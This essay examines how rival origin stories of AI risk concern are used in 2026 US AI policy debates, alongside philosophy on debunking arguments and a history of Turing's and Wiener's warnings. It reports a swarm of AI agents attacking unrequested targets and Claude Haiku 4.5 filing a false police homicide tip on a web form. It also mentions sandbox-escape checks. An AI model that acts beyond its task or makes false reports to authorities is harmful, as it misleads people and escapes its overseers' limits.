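# How rival accounts of where AI risk concern came from are used in policy disputes

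## The policy disputes and the groups involved

People who disagree about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence also disagree about where the fear of it came from. AI risk concern is the worry that advanced AI could escape human control and cause catastrophe or extinction. Some writers trace it to the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, who were writing around 1950. Others trace it to science fiction, to a philanthropic movement called effective altruism, to eugenics, or to the marketing of AI companies. Such an account becomes an origin story when someone uses it to make the concern seem more or less credible today. For example, a legislator may take the worry more seriously if they believe it began with Turing than if they believe it began as a sales pitch.

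### September 2026

In the United States, the argument over origins reached the top of government in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, rather than fake. In his account, researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to carry on.

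The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The figure is his personal estimate and does not come from a model or data set.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed on Saturday 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) argued that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which had sped up progress sharply since the summer. He also cited a recent incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six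 to twelve months. By Sunday, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, was asking whether Congress was asleep. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called for a law to put independent monitors inside every such company.

The administration responded on Monday 14 September, when President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that the whole thing was "a hoax". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that the Defense Department also posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" early that week. The slogan is about a philosophy, which makes it an odd reply to a proposal about the speed of AI development. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, read the slogan as an attempt to discredit public anxiety before Congress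 could legislate in response.

### What was at stake

Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In the Senate, John Kennedy had a "kill switch" bill, Josh Hawley had a safety bill and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these proposals. On 10 September, before Amodei's essay, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week.

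The longer fight was over state AI laws. Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption, and opponents of state AI rules had been seeking such a law since 2025. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, described a second push that November. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. News outlets reported that it blocked those laws, but Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) replied scathingly that a president cannot do that by order. The states acted as if Techdirt was right, and six months later they were regulating AI more, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported.

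A House draft of June 2026, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, offered a national framework for AI in exchange for a three-year override of state laws (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

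The newest issue in dispute was whether to limit the pace of development. Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting, and thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

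By 4 December a version of this idea had appeared in a federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation order companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judged that this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. They also pointed out that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time given how fast the field is moving.

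The table lists the main disputes in date order. The trade publication The Paypers summarised the requirements of the New York and California laws in November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law in July.

| Measure | Date | Main requirement | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Safety plans, a shutdown capability and outside audits for the costliest models | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
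| Federal moratorium | 2025 | A ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws, in the House version | The Senate struck it out, 99 to 1, in July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| Second override push | November 2025 | A bar on enforcing state AI laws | Never became law |
| Executive order on state AI laws | December 2025 | Federal agencies to act against state AI laws | Cannot void state laws by itself |
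| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, for developers with revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | June 2026 | A national framework, with a three-year override of state AI laws | Never became law |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Yearly independent audits of large developers, from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
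| FRONTIER Act (House) | July 2026, since revised | Evaluation by independent organisations; no binding federal safety standards | Pending |
| SAFE AI Act (House) | Outline, November 2026 | Government-set standards, government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on pace | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act (Senate) | December 2026 | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Pending |

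None of the three pending federal bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as a floor for the states to build on, and her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, stressed the room it leaves for Utah. Targeted News Service carried the announcement of Schiff's MONITOR Act on 3 December.

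### Who the parties are

AI safety researchers study how to prevent harm from AI systems, often catastrophic harm. Some test models for dangerous abilities, some study how models work internally, and some write proposals for regulation. They work at universities, at non-profits such as the evaluator METR and, in large numbers, at the companies whose products worry them. Hubinger is one, but sources differ on Coxon. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, wrote of two former Anthropic "safety researchers" who had spoken out that week, apparently including Coxon, but Stanciuc described him as working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities. If Stanciuc is right, Coxon is evidence that belief in the danger is not limited to safety staff.

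Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Nolan and Forlini date the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Malaria and farm animals were early causes. AI became a major one largely through longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists have a special reason to care about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

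Opponents apply the label "effective altruist" to people who don't use it for themselves. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the Washington Free Beacon, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "the effective altruist", although Scribner notes that neither he nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as one. Many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had close ties to the movement, but those ties do not establish that Amodei shares its beliefs.

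The rationalists are the community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong. They began separately from effective altruism, and someone can care about clear reasoning and dangerous AI without being interested in giving to charity. But the two groups share members, vocabulary and many worries, and outsiders often treat them as one.

AI ethics critics are scholars of bias, labour, surveillance and corporate power in AI. Many are linked to FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They mostly study harms from systems already in use. Many want strict regulation but distrust AI risk concern, which confuses people who expect these disputes to have two sides.

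The leading AI companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the systems, employ many of the people who warn about them, and lobby over the rules. Critics therefore suspect regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought this accusation, along with those of hype and "doomerism". ("Doomer" is a usually hostile word for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity.)

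Opponents of regulation include the Trump administration for most of this period, some investors, and accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The administration's main argument is that safety rules would let China win the race to advanced AI. Nolan and Forlini add a fear that a slowdown would sink the stock market. People who doubt that AI will cause extinction do not necessarily oppose regulation. The technology journalist Carl Franzen thinks Trump is right not to overreact to talk of doom, and expects any AI strong enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value it. Yet in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) also sees great value in political action on AI, because he fears what people will do to each other with it.

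Several of these groups took the same side on state laws. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move to override them since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On 16 September, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, which campaign on catastrophic risk, signed a letter to the Senate with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories, who also included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, and asked the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weak federal ones.

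### What "AI safety" covers

Much of the confusion between these groups comes from the name of the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the obvious definition, that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. That definition covers research on biased software, privacy and misinformation. Many people in the field would accept it if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice they often treat those topics as marginal and reserve the name for catastrophic risks from future systems. The two philosophers want practice to follow the definition, partly because what counts as AI safety affects who gets funding and whom politicians consult as experts.

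The meaning of "AI safety" has also changed, at least once on purpose. A founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015 to make their concern respectable by associating it with ordinary problems such as self-driving car crashes. This worked well enough that researchers with no interest in extinction began to use the term, and the original group had to coin "AI existential safety" to describe its own concern. Now "AI safety" is often shorthand for the extinction worry again. This is one participant's recollection, but it fits the confusion the same writer describes, in which ethics critics mistake safety researchers for accelerationists and accelerationists mistake them for ethics critics.

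"Who started AI safety?" therefore can't be answered well without a defined scope. A history of research on harm from software has to include work on bias and privacy, while a history of the fear of losing control of AI involves different people.

### Three meanings of "origin"

The question "where did this worry come from?" can have three meanings. The first is who originally stated the worry, which depends on dates and texts. The second is who built the institutions that study it, which involves money, jobs and organisations. The third is who brings it into policy now by drafting bills, signing letters and testifying.

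Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published a version of the worry that machines could slip out of their makers' control in the journal *Science* in 1960. Effective altruism did not exist until half a century later, so it cannot have stated the worry first. The movement did help fund AI institutions. Scribner reports that Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to the movement and now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that such groups have funded safety research for years. In late 2026, one of the people working to put the worry into law is Maloy, a Republican from Utah, whose stated reason is that companies should show they have done their homework before they release powerful systems.

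Arguments go wrong when people answer one of these questions as if it were another. Emil Michael, a Defense Department under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from" a dystopian ideology. This is partly true if he meant that effective altruists helped fund the field, but false if he meant that they first thought of the danger, since Turing and Wiener wrote about it before effective altruism existed. Defenders of the field can make the same mistake when they quote Turing or Wiener in reply to a complaint that a few rich donors influence AI policy. That complaint is about institutions, so showing that the idea is older doesn't answer it.

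## When the origin of a claim counts as evidence

Emil Michael didn't need to finish his argument on Fox News. Viewers could work out for themselves that they should distrust the people asking for a law. Most origin stories skip steps in this way, and the missing steps are often the weakest. In full, the argument runs:

1. **Starting point.** AI risk concern began with effective altruists. *Premise:* it did begin there, in whichever sense of "began" matters to the dispute.
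2. **Motive or reputation.** Effective altruists have a strange and gloomy philosophy. *Premise:* this philosophy led them to the worry, rather than anything they had learned about machines.
3. **Today's advocates.** The people who now want AI laws are carrying on the same project. *Premise:* they believe in the danger for the founders' reasons and have no better reasons of their own.
4. **The bill.** Congress should therefore reject what they propose. *Premise:* the bill has no merit unless these advocates are right about the danger.

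The argument from a flattering origin story has the same structure. Turing and Wiener saw the danger, they were brilliant and had nothing to sell, and today's researchers are their heirs, so Congress should pass the bill. This argument depends on equally strong premises, including the odd one that a mid-century warning about machines nobody had built supports a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

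People mostly argue about the first two premises, which concern history and character, but the last two are at least as doubtful. A legislator can share Maloy's reason for supporting the SAFE AI Act, that companies should do their homework first, without having any view on extinction. A limit on the pace of development could also be unworkable even if the danger is real. The doubts compound, so someone who gives each of the four premises a 70% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give only about a 24% chance to all four being true.

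### The genetic fallacy and debunking arguments

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false only by where it came from. ("Genetic" here refers to origins.) Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* says the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term in 1934. In the same period, Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone arrives at a theory from whether good reasons support it. Srinivasan thinks he was probably answering the Nazis, who condemned theories, including his, because of their Jewish origin. Reichenbach had lost his post in Berlin and was writing in Istanbul.

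The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a good example of the genetic fallacy in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). German scientists were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer, Hitler personally gave money to an institute that studied the hazards of tobacco, and Nazi Germany passed the first public smoking ban. When Western countries considered bans much later, the tobacco industry was quick to mention this history. The history may be accurate, but it is no reason to smoke, because the evidence against smoking no longer depends on anyone who worked under Hitler.

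Boudry nevertheless thinks the fallacy is a bad concept. People at a Ouija board unknowingly move the cup with tiny muscle movements, then conclude that a spirit is moving it because they feel it spell out messages. This explanation doesn't strictly disprove the spirit, but it removes their only reason to believe in one. For Boudry, a belief's history is irrelevant only when solid independent evidence supports the belief.

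The origin of AI risk concern matters more for some claims than for others. Researchers have records of models that worked around restrictions, and anyone can weigh those records without knowing who worried first. People who expect AI to end humanity have no comparable record to cite. They rely on arguments and on other people's judgement, and it is reasonable to ask where that judgement came from.

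A debunking argument challenges a belief by pointing to what caused it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, says it needs two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds the belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning it does not track the truth, as when someone decides what to believe by tossing a coin. If both premises hold and the person learns this, they are no longer justified in the belief. The belief may still be true, and the argument gives no reason to believe the opposite.

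The causal premise is hard to establish because it requires showing that the off-track cause produced the belief and that good reasons played no part. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no objection to relativity. Similarly, an engineer might first hear about dangerous AI at an effective altruism meeting and then spend five years testing models. The meeting explains why the engineer started looking, but the engineer may still believe in the danger because of the test results.

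An opponent might reply that the engineer still holds the belief because of friends, not the tests. Srinivasan discusses a similar exchange, in which a critic says that she is a feminist only because of a left-wing education. She answers that her views rest on reflection about women's experiences. The critic can't reject this answer without assuming that the reflection is unreliable, which is what he was supposed to show. The dispute over the engineer's belief likewise can't be settled without examining the tests.

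Debunking arguments can also apply to both sides of a dispute. Kahane lists self-interest among the influences on belief that do not track the truth, and it affects investors who would lose money in a slowdown as well as researchers whose grants depend on AI being seen as dangerous. A listener who discounts both groups is left uncertain and has no new reason to think AI is safe.

### Claims that the listener cannot check

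Much of what we know about history, science or politics comes from what other people tell us, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* observes. A senator who hears Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents is likewise relying on someone else's word. Some philosophers hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that this doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, since the listener can't believe both.

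Facts about the speaker then become evidence. In one of Goldman's examples, a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes hears someone describe the passing traffic. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until they open their eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. Jurors who did not see a crime can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. Senators can ask who pays an expert, whether the expert has worked with the newest models, and how the expert's earlier predictions turned out.

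Conflicts of interest matter for the same reason, but people often infer too much from them. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only to keep her seat. It would be a fallacy to conclude that the position is wrong, or that it must be right if it had cost her donations. But a voter who was relying on her judgement has still learned that she didn't use it.

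Klement explains that a claim's source can show the claim is probably false only if the source is "anti-reliable", which means wrong much more often than right. Wishful thinking and magic eight-balls are unreliable, but an eight-ball still gives the right answer half the time. An opponent who wants to refute AI risk concern by its origin would therefore have to show that effective altruists' alarm is evidence that AI is safe, not just that they are bad judges of AI.

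Klement also describes an argument that makes it fair to ask where a belief came from. Someone making this argument infers that a belief is true because its truth best explains why people hold it. For example, they might say that so many of the people who build AI fear it that there must be something to fear. A critic may then offer another explanation, such as that the builders all read the same books. If the critic's explanation is better, the argument fails, although the danger may still be real.

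The number of people who endorse a claim can overstate the evidence for it. Five signatures on a letter may come from five people who examined the question, or from one who did and four who trusted that person. A common funder makes the second possibility more plausible but doesn't establish it. Agreement within a field may also reflect who chose to enter it. Kahane gives the example of Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which nearly all philosophers accept as a decisive objection to the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates find it unconvincing, but few of them become philosophers. People who find AI risk unconvincing presumably seldom become AI safety researchers either, so agreement within that field is weaker evidence than it first appears.

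### How much a warning should count

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how these considerations fit together. Its odds form is:

**odds after a warning = odds before it × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the warning if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not real. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured these ratios for AI.

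Suppose a listener starts by giving the danger a 1% probability, or odds of 1 to 99. They then hear a warning that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds become 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. If they instead hear five independent warnings of this kind, the odds triple five times, to 243 to 99, a probability of about 71%.

Warnings are "independent" here only if, once we know whether the danger is real, one warning doesn't make another more likely. If four of the five speakers repeat the first, and would do so whether or not the danger was real, their warnings add no evidence and the probability stays at about 3%.

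Many real cases fall in between. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues against Goldman that opinions can add evidence even when they are not independent. This can happen if people check a claim a little before repeating it. If each of the four repeaters is 1.2 times as likely to pass on a true warning as a false one, the combined ratio is about 6.2 and the probability rises to about 6%.

Suppose there was only one warning, and the listener learns that its author would have issued it whatever the truth. The ratio is then 1, so a listener who had gone up to 3% should return to the starting 1%, but has no reason to go lower. Going lower would take a ratio of less than 1, which is the case of Klement's anti-reliable source. Many hostile origin stories overreach here because they present the loss of a reason to worry as evidence against the risk.

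A speaker's motives affect how strongly a warning counts as evidence. Suppose a founder who wins customers by warning about AI would do so with 60% probability if the danger is real and 40% if it isn't. The warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so it barely changes the listener's view. Now suppose an employee who would lose a job and valuable shares by speaking out would do so with 5% probability if the danger is real and 0.5% if it isn't. The employee is much less likely to say anything, but a warning from the employee is stronger evidence because it is 10 times as likely if the danger is real.

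| What the listener has heard | Combined ratio | Probability, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary warning | 3 | about 3% |
| Five independent warnings | 243 | about 71% |
| Five repetitions of one warning | 3 | about 3% |
| One warning and four repeaters who check a little | 6.2 | about 6% |
| One wholly discredited warning | 1 | 1% |
| One warning from someone who profits by it | 1.5 | about 1.5% |
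| One warning from someone who loses by it | 10 | about 9% |

Coxon's resignation looks more like the employee's case than the founder's because he gave up a job, although people who resign in public can also gain an audience. Company size also matters. Among 1,000 employees like the imaginary one, about five would speak out even if there were no danger, and about fifty would if there were. A single resignation from a large company is therefore weaker evidence than the 9% suggests, and a listener should also ask how many colleagues had the same information and stayed.

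### When outsiders can inspect the evidence

All of this matters less once the listener can examine the evidence directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the point in *Argument Screens Off Authority* with a garden sprinkler that sometimes runs at night. If you know only that it is night, you should think it likelier that the pavement is slippery. Once you know that the sprinkler is on, the hour tells you nothing more. In the same way, an expert's belief is evidence because experts tend to respond to good arguments, so a listener who fully knows the argument has little left to learn from the expert's belief:

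**P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)**

By the same reasoning, a speaker's bad motives should matter little to someone who has the whole argument and can follow it. Yudkowsky concedes that no one is ever quite in that position. A better expert is more likely to know of counterevidence, and judging a step in an argument may take thirty years of experience. A reader of the post objected that on a subject like global warming, which involves so many observations, a layperson would do better to choose an authority than to check the evidence. Legislators may likewise prefer to rely on an authority when dealing with AI.

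Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026, on its models' unintended actions on real websites, is a useful test because Anthropic is the kind of source people distrust. It sells the models, and critics say AI companies profit from talk of danger. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. The model filled it in, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the perpetrator. Anthropic's instructions ruled out actions such as logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

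Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reported that the Philadelphia police learned of this tip only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records, so its existence doesn't rest on the company's word alone. A sceptic can use the same details to argue that the episode was minor, since the instructions had a gap and the tip ended up as spam. People can disagree about what happened and how much it matters without discussing Anthropic's motives.

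Anthropic's motives become relevant again where outsiders can't check its claims. The police records show that a tip arrived, but only Anthropic's logs can show that Claude wrote it and what its instructions were. The company also described an incident on another government website without naming the site, and outsiders can't tell whether it found every incident. In an earlier assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic published a transcript, which is much better than a summary, so that others could build on its analysis.

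Reassuring claims need the same scrutiny. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic wrote that it had searched recent evaluations and found no cases of a model breaking out of its sandbox (a sealed test environment) to reach outside resources. Readers can't repeat that search, and the company has an interest in the result.

A false tip is also far less serious than extinction. Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk is a judgement about systems that mostly don't exist yet, so his experience and employer remain relevant to how much anyone should rely on it.

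### Which evidence people look for

Evidence that anyone can check may still exist only because somebody decided to look for it. Anthropic looks for models that escape their test environments because it worries about losing control of them. An organisation that began with concern about racist policing might spend the same money investigating wrongful arrests. Both could report their findings accurately, but a legislator who compared the harms by counting reports would partly be measuring how much funding went into studying each one. A community's origin can therefore affect what is known about AI even when it gives no reason to doubt any single finding.

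Scholars of science and technology call the shared visions behind such choices "sociotechnical imaginaries". Sheila Jasanoff, who developed the idea, defines them as visions of a desirable future that a group shares, institutions support, and people expect science and technology to bring about. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applies the idea to AI risk and treats these visions as forces that shape agendas, funding and regulation.

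Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one manifesto-like text from each of three camps. *The Problem* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt the development of superintelligence. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the *Research Philosophy* (2022) is from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which puts communities harmed by technology first. They asked what future each text describes, whose interests and values it favours, what role it gives science and technology, and how much room it leaves for human choice.

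MIRI fears extinction and favors global coordination. Andreessen expects abundance if entrepreneurs are free to build, and sees regulation as an obstacle. DAIR wants affected communities to take part in research and have the right to refuse harmful systems.

More surprisingly, Oldenburg and Papyshev find that all three texts are deterministic, in that each presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. This finding depends on a broad definition of determinism. "This will end badly unless we stop" is a conditional forecast, and MIRI's proposed "off switch" would make no sense if nobody could use it. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves note that DAIR explicitly challenges deterministic accounts.

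They propose instead that policymakers collect and publish cases of harm from existing AI systems and revise the rules as they learn. This is also a choice about which evidence to seek. It would document recurring harms well but provide much less evidence about a catastrophe that could happen only once. They discuss this objection but don't fully resolve it.

The study can't show that any of the three visions has influenced policy, although it describes them as "increasingly materializing in state policy". One text can't represent a whole camp, and manifestos tend to be starker than the positions of people who negotiate bills. MIRI's text also appeared two years after one of the policies discussed, President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used the computing power behind a model as a trigger for regulation. MIRI's ideas are older than its text and could have reached the order's drafters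 another way, but the drafters could also have chosen computing power because it is easy to measure. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers and suggest that future researchers interview the people involved.

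## The founding scientists: Turing, Wiener, Good and the 1972 Serbelloni meeting

In the most flattering origin story for AI risk concern, the worry began with people who helped create computing and cybernetics. In 1951 Turing said he expected machines to take control, in 1960 Wiener warned about badly chosen goals, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described machines that design ever better machines. People who tell this story conclude that the worry is neither new nor fringe, and that politicians shouldn't laugh at it.

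### Who tells this story, and why

When a reporter asked at a White House press conference in early 2023 whether it was crazy to worry that everyone on Earth would die because of AI, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughed. In *Facing AI extinction*, published in New Scientist, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) answered that the worry is unfortunately not crazy. He pointed out that pioneers such as Turing had cautioned that machines would take control, and asked why so many of today's researchers play this down. That July, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell repeated Turing's warning to a Senate subcommittee.

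The journalist Kelsey Piper gives a fuller version in *A Field Guide to AI Safety*, published in issue 03 of Asterisk, the magazine's 2023 AI issue. She was answering two complaints: that the risk of extinction is a fringe idea which has only just reached the mainstream, and that it is meant to distract people from the harms of existing AI. She quotes Turing and adds that Good agreed with him, as did Stephen Hawking much later. The prominent signatories of the Center for AI Safety's letter on extinction that May were therefore restating a worry as old as computers. The worry is also older than any of the companies now building the most advanced models, so they can't have invented it. Piper ends by arguing that experts disagree too much about the danger for whoever develops the technology first to make the big decisions alone.

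Piper is more careful than many people who use this argument. She says the concern has a long history but the field trying to address it was fringe until very recently. The masthead of Asterisk, which published her essay, lists Open Philanthropy as a funder and the effective altruist charity Effective Ventures as a sponsor. Effective altruist money therefore helped to publish an essay on how old the worry is, but that has no bearing on what Turing said in 1951, which anyone can look up.

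Researchers who write the history of their own field also start with Turing. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) says the field has matured "from pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline". As evidence of the speculation, it cites Turing's admission that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. But Turing wrote that in 1950 about whether machines could think, not whether they would be dangerous.

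Writers still use this story. In May 2026, the newsletter writer feifan opened *The case for AI safety* (2026) with the same lines from Turing that Piper had quoted, just above the news that an OpenAI model had settled an 80-year-old problem in geometry. These writers all quote Turing so that readers will take the subject seriously, but they argue for their policies on other grounds.

### Turing's radio talk

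The famous line comes from *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk Turing gave on *The '51 Society*, a BBC programme in which a panel responded to a guest speaker. The panel's regulars included the mathematicians Max Newman and Peter Hilton, who had both worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Turing's typescript is at King's College, Cambridge.

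The heresy in the title was that a machine could think. Turing spent almost the whole talk defending this idea, mainly by sketching a machine that would learn from experience as a child does at school. It would have rules for choosing what to do, and a way of replacing those rules with better ones. He waited until the last paragraph to suppose, for the sake of argument, that such machines were possible, and to ask what would follow.

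Turing began with a joke that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thought they were probably wrong, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He expected the machines to soon outstrip our "feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

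Piper and feifan both replace the sentence about machines not dying and talking to each other with an ellipsis, so their readers see Turing's "therefore" without the reasons for it. They also omit the reference to Butler and the joke. In full, the passage sounds less like a warning and more like a provocative end to an evening's talk. Turing didn't say that the outcome would be a catastrophe or suggest that anyone should prevent it. He also didn't explain why machines cleverer than people would want to control them, which is what most sceptics ask today.

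Turing was more direct in another BBC talk that year, where he spoke of the danger that machines might supersede us. But he called the prospect "remote but not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years. The 2015 article *Mocking AI Panic* presents this estimate and the line about machines taking control as if they came from one talk. It does include the estimate, which advocates of urgent legislation have little reason to mention.

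### Wiener on purposes and speed

Much more of Wiener's article is about danger. Wiener adapted *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) from a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959 to a committee on science and human welfare. The article fills less than four pages of *Science*, and even its long passage about board games supports the warning.

Wiener used IBM's checkers program to rebut the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. Many had concluded from this belief that people would always stay in control. The program gave weights to features such as the number and mobility of its pieces, and adjusted those weights by comparing the games it had won with those it had lost. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it. He had written every rule for learning but could no longer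 predict its moves.

Speed made this dangerous, because even if we can in principle understand everything a machine does, we might not do so until after it has acted. Wiener compared our position to that of a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no feedback from them about where his limbs are. Similarly, people might have the power to switch a machine off but not find out in time that they should.

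A machine like this will also pursue exactly the goal it has. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, unsaleable bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. He concluded that we had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is ...".

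Safety researchers like that sentence because it describes what they now call the alignment problem. Quoted alone, it makes Wiener sound mainly concerned with superintelligence. But he thought machines could be dangerous without exceeding human intelligence if they were fast and hard to understand, and he expected the brain to remain better at some things for a long time. He did think Butler's catastrophe came nearer as machines operated at a higher level, and he compared the problem to slavery, since an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient and can't fully have both. Most of his argument, though, applies just as well to the software that companies and armies use now, so ethics critics could quote it against a badly designed welfare system as easily as MIRI could quote it against superintelligence.

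Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would decide when to launch the weapons. Humanity would probably be gone before the machines had learned enough from real wars, so they would have to train on war games. If the scoring in those games differed from what the country wanted, a machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country.

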